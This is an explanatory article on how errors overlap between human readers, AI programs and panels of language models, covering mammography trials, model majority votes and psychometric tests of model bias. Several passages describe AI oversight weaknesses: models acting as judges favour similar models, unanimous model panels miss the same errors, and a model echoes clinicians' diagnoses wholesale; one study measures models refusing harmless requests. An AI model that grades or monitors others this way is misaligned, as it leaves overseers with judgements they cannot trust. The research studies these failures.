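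Two radiologists judged 76% of the false alarms to be plainly normal. The share was 93% when they could compare the image with an earlier mammogram and 58% when they could not. However, they already knew that none of these women had cancer, and the researchers had included only images that both original readers had passed. The review therefore shows what kind of false alarm people can dismiss, but not how often people and programs raise the same false alarms.

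### Counting the shared misses

Estimating r requires a record of both readers' verdicts on the same cases. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms for detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, did this for bleeding in the brain, using 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. The radiologist on call, usually a trainee, had read each scan first, and a specialist had read it again within a few days.

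The researchers confirmed 176 bleeds. The first reader missed 24 of them and the best of three programs missed 17. If these misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 2.3 of the same bleeds. They actually shared 7 misses, an error correlation of about 0.26. The first reader and the program together would still have missed only 4% of bleeds, compared with 14% for the first reader alone. The two radiologists together missed 8 bleeds, so by this measure the program was as useful as the specialist. The other two programs missed 64 and 68 bleeds.

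This calculation favors the program because it assumes that a radiologist would accept all its correct marks and reject all its false ones. It also leaves out any bleeds that both radiologists and all three programs missed, since the researchers did not recheck the 3,517 scans that all five had passed as clear. Five such bleeds would raise the number missed by both the first reader and the best program from 7 to 12, and the error correlation to 0.39.

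Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, want hospitals to count shared errors before they adopt a language model as a second opinion. Clinicians would record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and an assessor would compare both with a reference answer. In their made-up example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5%, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 0.71%. An error correlation of only about 0.1 doubles the shared errors because rare errors seldom coincide by chance.

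The audit is sensible but needs a very large sample. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the level expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a pair with truly unrelated errors would pass in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis for 20,000 patients before buying software.

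### A machine or a radiologist as first reader

Counting errors on separate readings also doesn't show what happens when one reader sees the other's work. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this with mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. Five radiologists and a commercial program did the first readings. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases as second readers, with the first reader's marks shown as boxes on the images.

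For each case, a computer chose at random whether the marks came from the program or a radiologist, and whether the second reader would be told which. Second readers could accept marks, reject them or add their own, and their decision was final. They had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

| | Program first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first readers alone | 74.0% | 84.5% |
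| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Cancers found by first readers alone | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Cancers found in the end | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Healthy breasts cleared by first readers alone | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Healthy breasts cleared in the end | 79.5% | 83.6% |

(The study's abstract gives the final figures in the left-hand column as the program's own.)

Final accuracy was lower when the program read first, mainly because it raised many false alarms. The second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms on large benign calcifications (29 of 46), 46% on small ones (81 of 177) and 21% on benign masses (9 of 42). This fits the Norwegian review, in which radiologists could usually see that the programs' marks on calcifications were harmless. Benign masses look more like cancer, so reducing false alarms on masses would probably help second readers more than no longer marking large calcifications.

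The effect on missed cancers is more worrying. Second readers added about 6 percentage points to the share of cancers found when a radiologist read first, but fewer than 2 points when the program did. One reason is that they rejected 13 correct marks, all made by the program. By a rough calculation, the machine-first double readings missed about 27 cancers, nearly half of which the program had marked and the second readers had dismissed. The readers may have come to distrust the program because of its false alarms.

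In Norway, a disagreement over one of those 13 cancers would have gone to a consensus meeting. Such meetings might have caught some of them, though Sossavi and colleagues cite evidence from a Swedish trial that consensus meetings give less weight to findings flagged by a program than to those flagged by a radiologist.

The absolute figures shouldn't be applied to ordinary screening. If 0.6% of the breasts had been cancerous, as in a normal population, these readers would have recalled 208 of every 1,000 with the program first and 168 with a radiologist first, whereas Norway recalls about 33 women per 1,000. Readers who see cancer in more than a third of the women, and have no earlier images, are bound to be more suspicious than usual. The comparison between the two kinds of first reader is sounder, because each second reader was randomly assigned to one of them.

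### Deference to a mark

A reader who sees a box around a shadow may judge the shadow suspicious even though it would not have caused concern on an unmarked image. Psychologists call this tendency to defer to a machine "automation bias". It would raise the correlation between the two readers' errors, since the human would repeat the machine's mistakes. An absence of marks could have the same effect by reassuring the human that there is nothing to find.

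In some of the figures from Sossavi and colleagues, second readers seem to defer to first readers. They let 79% of the false alarms on masses stand. In the 368 readings of breasts with cancer, counting both kinds of first reader, first readers missed 52 cancers and second readers missed 45. Both missed the same cancer 32 times, when about 6 would be expected by chance, so the error correlation was about 0.61.

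But the experiment cannot show how much of this was deference, because the second readers always saw the first reader's marks. Without the marks, they might still have found the same masses suspicious. They might also have missed the same cancers, since a cancer that one radiologist overlooks on an unmarked image is often hard for the next one to see.

The researchers compared first readings that were equally right or wrong and found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the program had gone first. They take this as a sign that people examine a machine's opinion more sceptically than a colleague's. But the program's mistakes may have been easier to spot. A box around a large harmless calcification is more obviously wrong than a colleague's doubt about an ambiguous shadow.

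The study chose at random whether to name the first reader, so the errors should have been equally hard in both groups, which makes this comparison cleaner. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had made the marks and in 13.6% when they didn't. Knowing the source evidently made them more critical. Both groups saw marks, though, so the comparison still doesn't measure the effect of seeing a mark.

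Measuring that requires the same people to read the same images with and without a program's marks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports such an experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans, some of which a program had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. On those scans, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 with them. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 readings without the marks and 14 with them, and the most experienced did so in 19 both times.

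So deference does occur, and experience seems to protect against it, at least in this small group. Training may protect less. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, although the doctors had received 20 hours of teaching about AI. Language models can also defer to clinicians. In another trial they cite, a model's answer included the clinician's entire list of diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first.

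One solution is to hide the machine's result until the radiologists have judged the image. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the machine's results. If the machine's score was high enough, the case went to the consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the judgments independent, but it saves no work because two people still read every image.

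### The MASAI trial

The first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), deliberately showed radiologists the program's output. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images without marks, then switched on marks showing suspicious areas. The program also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false.

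Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms if they knew cancer was unlikely and look harder if they knew it was likely.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result, which concerned interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

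| | AI-supported | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

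The trial's designers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for a smaller workload. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. It did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, and an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) describes the 12% fall as non-significant.

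The trial found significantly higher sensitivity in the AI group, at 80.5% (338/420) compared with 73.8% (262/355). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the difference came from extra detections. Some of these extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. Others may never have harmed the women who had them, and finding those would raise sensitivity without helping anyone.

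Hernström and colleagues give some reason to think that many of the extra cancers were worth finding. Most were small and invasive, and the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. The next round of screening will be more informative, because the AI group should then have fewer advanced cancers if AI support finds dangerous ones earlier.

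### Why patients had to be followed

A woman has a biopsy only after somebody suspects cancer. When two readers clear a mammogram, their agreement looks the same whether she is healthy or both have missed a tumour. Neither measuring agreement more precisely nor adding a third reader who misses the same tumours would distinguish the two cases. In the brain-scan study, this problem affected 3,517 scans. In MASAI, some women whom every reader had cleared were later diagnosed with cancer, and the researchers could count them.

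Follow-up has limits too, because a slow-growing cancer that the readers missed may not be found within two years, and a fast-growing cancer found in that time may not have been visible at screening. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The interval cancer rate is therefore a poor measure of reading errors, but it works well for comparing two similar groups, because tumours that were not visible at screening should be about equally common in both.

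Random assignment made the MASAI groups similar. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes a large German study in which radiologists instead chose when to use the AI software. The worklist already showed which examinations the software had classified as normal. Some radiologists read those with the software and then switched it off for the rest, so the mammograms read without AI included more of the suspicious ones. The researchers had to change their analysis after discovering this.

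### What MASAI does not reveal about the program

A health service deciding whether to adopt this way of working can use MASAI's results directly. The results are much less informative about the program's own error profile, because the trial changed several things at once. Most mammograms had one human reader instead of two, radiologists saw risk scores, and some images had marks on them. Radiologists could have found the extra cancers because of the marks, because they looked more closely at images with high scores, or both.

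An interval cancer in the AI group could also have arisen in different ways. The program might have given the woman a low score, so that only one radiologist read her images, perhaps with less care than usual. Or it might have given her a high score, but two radiologists decided not to recall her. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in the riskiest group, so they cleared about 400 women whom the program had flagged. Most of these women were presumably healthy, but any cancer among them would be the radiologists' error rather than the program's. The total of 82 interval cancers does not show how many arose in each way.

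In the interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, screening found cancer in only 6 of the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, but in 208 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10. This shows that the program ranked risk well among the cancers that screening found. It doesn't settle whether the program underrated other cancers, because a radiologist who saw a low score had a reason not to look very hard and so was less likely to find a cancer that the program had underrated.

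A good overall result could also hide a weakness for one type of cancer. Detection rose for most types in MASAI, but radiologists with AI support found 31 invasive lobular cancers, compared with 40 under ordinary double reading. Lobular cancers can be subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than most to become interval cancers. The difference in MASAI is small enough to be due to chance, but a Spanish study with a different design found the same pattern, also in small numbers. Another study did not find that these cancers get low scores.

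The program never scored the mammograms of women in MASAI's control group, so its errors could not be compared with those of the radiologists who read them. *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) reports that Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says her team is now running the program on those images. (The article's headline gets the interval-cancer result backwards.) Once that is done, the researchers will have verdicts from radiologists who had not seen the program's output, the program's scores for the same women, and a record of who developed cancer. They could then estimate how the program's errors correlate with the radiologists', including on cancers that everyone missed at the time and that surfaced within two years. The team is also re-examining the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original images.

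The estimate would still depend on local reading practice. Second readers in Skåne see the first reader's verdict, so the two readers' errors probably overlap more than in Norway, where they read independently. A machine that matches a Swedish second reader might not match a Norwegian one. All the mammograms were taken with one make of X-ray machine and read at one centre, mostly by experienced radiologists.

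The trial also tested a version of Transpara that was in use in 2021, and suppliers update such programs regularly. Lång and colleagues plan to store the mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This would show whether a new version misses cancers that the old one detected. It would not show how radiologists respond to the new scores, which may matter as much, since radiologists cleared most of the women to whom the old version gave the highest risk scores.

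## Asking several models for a second opinion

Consulting a second language model costs far less than consulting a second radiologist. So developers who don't trust one model's answer often ask several models the same question, then take the majority answer or average the estimates.

Experience with juries and committees suggests that asking several models should work. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single voter if every voter is right more often than wrong and their errors are independent. Three people who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), and with enough such voters the majority is almost always right. Averaging numerical estimates works similarly, because some people guess too high and others too low, so part of the error cancels.

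Jurors are never fully independent, because they hear the same evidence and may read the same newspapers. Their votes are still worth combining if their errors overlap only a little.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Suppose each forecaster's errors have variance v. The average of n independent forecasts then has an error variance of v/n. If the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r, the variance is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n instead. An equally good average would need this many independent forecasters:

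effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for samples in which neighbours give similar answers.

| Error correlation | 3 opinions | 9 opinions | Unlimited opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The bottom row comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet. All three are now old. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so together they count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the value for an unlimited number of such models.) Spiro puts the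 usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people count as about 2.1 independent forecasters.

The gap between models and people is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because every error depends partly on the outcome. If two forecasters always answer close to 50%, with small variations, both are about 50 points too low when an event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors therefore correlate almost perfectly, even though the variations in their answers are unrelated. The human figure also comes from different questions, since it was published in a 2014 paper, before Metaculus opened.

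All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is a clearer sign of a shared fault than the correlation, which does not reflect errors that are the same on every question. Averaging the three forecasts would still give estimates about 11 points too high.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared models and people on the same items. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes gave about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Across this and two similar datasets, ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, which implies a correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison is biased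 in favour of the people, because the reference answer was the majority view of 100 annotators, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

The most extreme result comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (November 2026), in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made trading calls on the same shares. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, whereas three independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

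### Whether better models share more mistakes

Error consistency, the measure used for image classifiers, adjusts for accuracy but counts two different wrong answers as a match. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for multiple-choice questions by counting agreement differently.

Observed agreement becomes the chance that two models would pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the chance that they would do so if they were right independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models each give the correct option an average probability of 60% on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or about 0.41. If their observed agreement is 0.70, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.49.

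Goel and colleagues calculated this for 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, so the better models shared more of their mistakes.

Similarity also affects how models grade one another. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

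*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Here too, more accurate pairs agreed more. But random choice is a weak baseline, because examiners write wrong options to be tempting, and people who don't know the answer would also tend to choose the same ones. A group of human test takers would have been a better comparison.

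### The same applicants rejected everywhere

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job seekers. Twenty models rated 60 real résumés against real job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰ of applicants, or 0.3%, would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model to fill the same kind of job, about 20% got none. If every firm had used the same model, all of them would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and 75% would have got no interview.

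Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% is not a rate of unfair rejection. But an applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to get a fresh assessment from the next firm than one would expect from the number of firms.

In a version of the simulation where each firm could hire only one person, shared errors helped the applicants who found work. They got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers. When the firms used the latest model from each developer, they were best at hiring the people whom human raters had scored highly. Those models shared more errors than randomly chosen models did, but they were accurate enough to make up for it.

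### Majority votes on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in October 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while Gemini alone scored 0.905.

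The 15 models averaged 0.746, and only four of them beat the vote. A law firm that didn't know which model was best would gain about ten points by polling them all instead of picking one at random, but if it had first tested them on Colombian law, it would do better to use Gemini alone.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean the models collectively know the answers. The figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

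Faulty questions account for some of the shared errors. Two of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models had not received, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". But there were only 27 questions that 12 or more of the models got wrong, so most of the shared errors must have other causes.

The best member usually beats the vote in smaller panels too. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tried every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models on three sets of questions. The majority beat the trio's best member in 10%, 5% and 0.6% of cases. The two weaker models overruled a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a mistaken one. Users may not know in advance which model is best, so Kim also used half the questions to pick the best member and compared it with the vote on the other half. The vote won more often,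 but only in 16%, 13% and 3% of cases.

Choosing models for their variety is difficult. One measure of diversity in the study was the share of questions that two models did not both get right, and its correlation with low accuracy was 0.97 to 0.99. A developer who used this measure to pick the most "diverse" panel would mostly pick weak models.

### When a unanimous panel is wrong

A cautious developer might act only on verdicts that several models agree on unanimously. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested this with four models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The models sorted the conditions in rules that AI agents have to follow into those a simple program can check, such as whether a firm kept its logs for 24 months, and those that take judgement, such as whether a disclosure is "adequate". The dangerous mistake is to hand a question of judgement to a program,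 because nobody then looks at it again.

When all four models agreed that a program could check a condition, they were right 99% of the time on invented rules and 97% of the time on the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates American brokers. On 73 conditions written for a working credit agent, they were right 83% of the time. The share of checkable conditions was about two-thirds in both the legal texts and the agent's rules, so it doesn't explain the difference in accuracy between them.

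The effect of requiring unanimity depended on the direction of the models' errors. In the legal texts, Llama wrongly called 37% of the judgement conditions checkable, but GPT-4o did so for only 1%. Requiring every model to agree that a condition was checkable therefore kept the panel's rate of this error no higher than GPT-4o's. On the agent's rules, all four models erred towards "checkable", and GPT-4o had the highest error rate, at 71%. One rule forbade the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer had explicitly given it. The rule looked checkable by a simple lookup because it named a data field for logged consent, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the lookup would only show what the agent had recorded.

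The samples are small. The 97% and 83% correspond to about one error among 33 approved conditions and seven among 41. The second figure also depends on how Rhodes classified 20 of the agent's conditions that called for both a program and a judge. Rhodes counted them as needing judgement. If they had counted as checkable, at most four of the 41 approvals could have been wrong.

Adding another model as a referee did not solve the problem because it tended to miss the same errors as the panel. Rhodes had more success writing each check as a program and testing it, for example by confirming that it read only data the agent could not alter. This method rejected five of the seven wrong approvals, but it was also much stricter overall, approving 20 conditions where the unanimous panel had approved 41.

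### Why models make the same mistakes

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for models making the same errors, because developers all draw on the public web. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes four models from competing companies that answered questions about 300 writing systems. The models overestimated and underestimated the same features by similar amounts. Shared training data would explain this well, but the study didn't vary that data, so it cannot rule out other causes.

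Spiro found a hint that the models had picked up human errors. The topics on which the three models most overestimated the likelihood of events were largely those on which Metaculus users had been overconfident before ChatGPT appeared. The correlation was 0.87, but it is based on five topics.

Two models from the same developer are only somewhat more likely to give the same wrong answer. In the larger of Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards, with 349 models, pairs from one developer agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. The difference was 2.2 points in the smaller leaderboard and too small to distinguish from chance on the résumés. In the smaller leaderboard, accuracy had a larger effect than developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about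 13.5 points more often than an average pair.

In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three highest correlations were all between models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs.

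The evidence on architecture, the basic design of the network, is mixed. In the larger leaderboard, pairs with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 points more often. But a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that switching to Mamba, a quite different design, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes distinctive. They also found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity among models with extra training to follow instructions, so this training may make models more alike. Separating these causes would require equally good models that differ in only one respect. Goel and colleagues note that nobody yet has a reliable way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

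### What a mixed panel can still catch

Mixing model families reduces the overlap in their errors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of different models in a committee had a low enough correlation for majority voting to help in practice. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how much mixing helps. They had 15 openly available models from five families judge whether claims were true, then counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim, across 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

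The comparison between families used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to read each verdict instead of using the model's written answer. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for mixed pairs, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, mixed pairs again had a lower correlation than pairs within a family (0.35 compared with 0.42), but the share was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

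Mixing model families helps only a little because two models, like two readers of a mammogram, make some of the same errors by chance. Among families with more than one model, and with the first type of probe, this chance overlap was 4.9% of false claims within families and 5.1% across them. Mixing families could reduce only the remaining overlap, which was 4.9% within families and 3.8% across them. A more accurate second model would also reduce the chance overlap. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by testing particular pairs than by choosing models from different companies.

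Disagreement is still a useful warning. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, the two models disagreed on about two-fifths of the items that the more accurate one got wrong. Kohli's nine models were right on 90.9% of the items on which they all agreed and 63.1% of the rest. Someone with time to review only part of the work should therefore start with the items on which the models disagree.

Reviewing only the close votes would be risky. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) had seven models vote on whether code was correct. They wrongly rejected 33.7% of the correct code on close votes and 7.5% on the others, so a close vote was a useful warning of this kind of error. But they also accepted 39.1% of the faulty code on votes that were not close, and a review of only the close votes would have missed those errors.

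Gorbett and colleagues found a way to catch some of these silent errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. It fails when both models make the same mistake consistently, for example by accepting that 61 is more than 72 and rejecting that it is less, because their answers then look the same as agreement on the right answer.

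## Questionnaires and matched applications as tests for bias

In the simulated job market, employers who used different models often turned down the same applicants. Those rejections would be more troubling if race or sex had influenced them, but the scores alone cannot show whether either did. Social scientists have the same problem with human recruiters. They can use a questionnaire to ask people about their attitudes, or they can send employers applications that differ only in a name or other sign of the applicant's group and count the replies.

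Researchers now use both methods on language models. The questionnaire takes much less work, since someone could read a few dozen short answers instead of thousands of letters or hiring decisions. But it only works if a model's answers about women are related to how it treats them.

### How psychologists validate a questionnaire

People taking the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." Before psychologists trust a test like this, they check its reliability, for example by rewording the statements and seeing whether the same people give the same answers. They also look for evidence of validity by checking whether scores correlate with scores on related tests and with behaviour. People who score high on sexism tend to score higher on racism, and researchers have linked the kind of sexism this inventory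 measures to worse evaluations of female job applicants and fewer recommendations for management jobs.

All this evidence comes from people and, as with exams, may not apply to models. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of the statement "I worry about the future." A person who agrees with it presumably does so because they worry, but a model may agree only because such words often appear together in its training data.

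Models' answers can also depend on details that should not matter. Lin describes an experiment in which GPT models chose between two outcomes of a moral dilemma. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of their preferences. In another study, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

### Sexism scores and reference letters

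In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave the sexism inventory, a racism scale and a questionnaire about moral values to 17 models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also gave each model an everyday task related to each questionnaire. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and a program counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities, and the researchers checked whether white users were sent to better-off areas than Black users. For moral values, the models gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

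The scores were fairly reliable by some measures. When the researchers reworded the statements, most models gave the same answers about as often as 150 Americans who took both versions. Most models kept at least three-quarters of their answers when the prompt ended with a question mark instead of a colon.

Reversing the answer options, so that the scale started with "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree", had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer for only 19% of the sexism statements, and Llama 3.1 8B for 28% of the racism ones. This change makes little difference to people, so a psychologist might not think to test it.

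Scores on the different questionnaires were related roughly as they are in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Jung and colleagues take this as confirmation that the expected relationships hold in models, but the evidence is thin. With 17 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.49 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, and the other two correlations they tested were weaker.

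The questionnaire scores did not predict behaviour. Their correlations with bias in the everyday tasks were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score, but its letters for women were full of phrases like "warm and generous spirit", which can count against a candidate for a senior job. Larger models in a family tended to show more racial bias in housing advice but less on the questionnaire.

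One possible reason is that a blunt statement about women triggers the caution that developers train into models, while a request for a letter does not. People also hide views they expect others to condemn, but their questionnaire scores still correlate somewhat with their behaviour.

The study used only one task for each attitude, and counting words like "warm" is a crude measure of sexism. Results on another task might have matched the scores better. Even so, an employer who used the sexism scores to choose a model for writing references could easily have picked one of the worse ones.

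### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. These traits come from factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers are correlated. For example, people who call themselves talkative usually deny being reserved, so both questions belong to extraversion. If a model's answers don't group in the same way, adding them up to get an extraversion score makes little sense.

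Jung and colleagues cite two studies in which models' answers formed arbitrary groups unlike the human ones. But factor analysis needs many respondents, and it isn't obvious what should count as a respondent when testing models. Researchers can treat different models as respondents, or have one model play many different people.

In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) found that models given written descriptions of people to play matched the human groups only weakly. The match improved to about 0.85, where 1 is perfect, after they added trainable parts to a model and gave it real people's trait scores.

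*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, a 2026 study of models that stand in for particular people, is an apparent counterexample. It found that questions from a standard Big Five inventory fell into the five expected groups almost every time. This does not establish that a model has a personality of its own, because the groups may come from the people the models were imitating. They may also come from the models' knowledge of the inventory, since Lin points out that its questions appear word for word on the web.

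Perhaps human traits are the wrong ones to ask models about. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new questions about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times. Their answers formed five stable groups, including verbosity and guardedness, and these groups did not match the Big Five.

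The new questionnaire was highly reliable, but its scores were still a poor guide to the models' behaviour. Contreras had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing for the same five traits. On average, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.09 with these ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

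People and model graders agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved (a correlation of 0.51), so poor ratings were not the main problem. Self-descriptions came close to people's ratings only on verbosity (a correlation of 0.40), and with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

Models' self-descriptions of responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to its user, correlated at 0.53 with model graders' ratings and at 0.18 with people's. A developer who validated the questionnaire using only model graders might therefore have concluded that the responsiveness part worked.

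### Matched applications to employers

Matched applications test how recruiters act, without asking about their attitudes. In the best-known study, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some had names common among White Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and others had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Résumés with White names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

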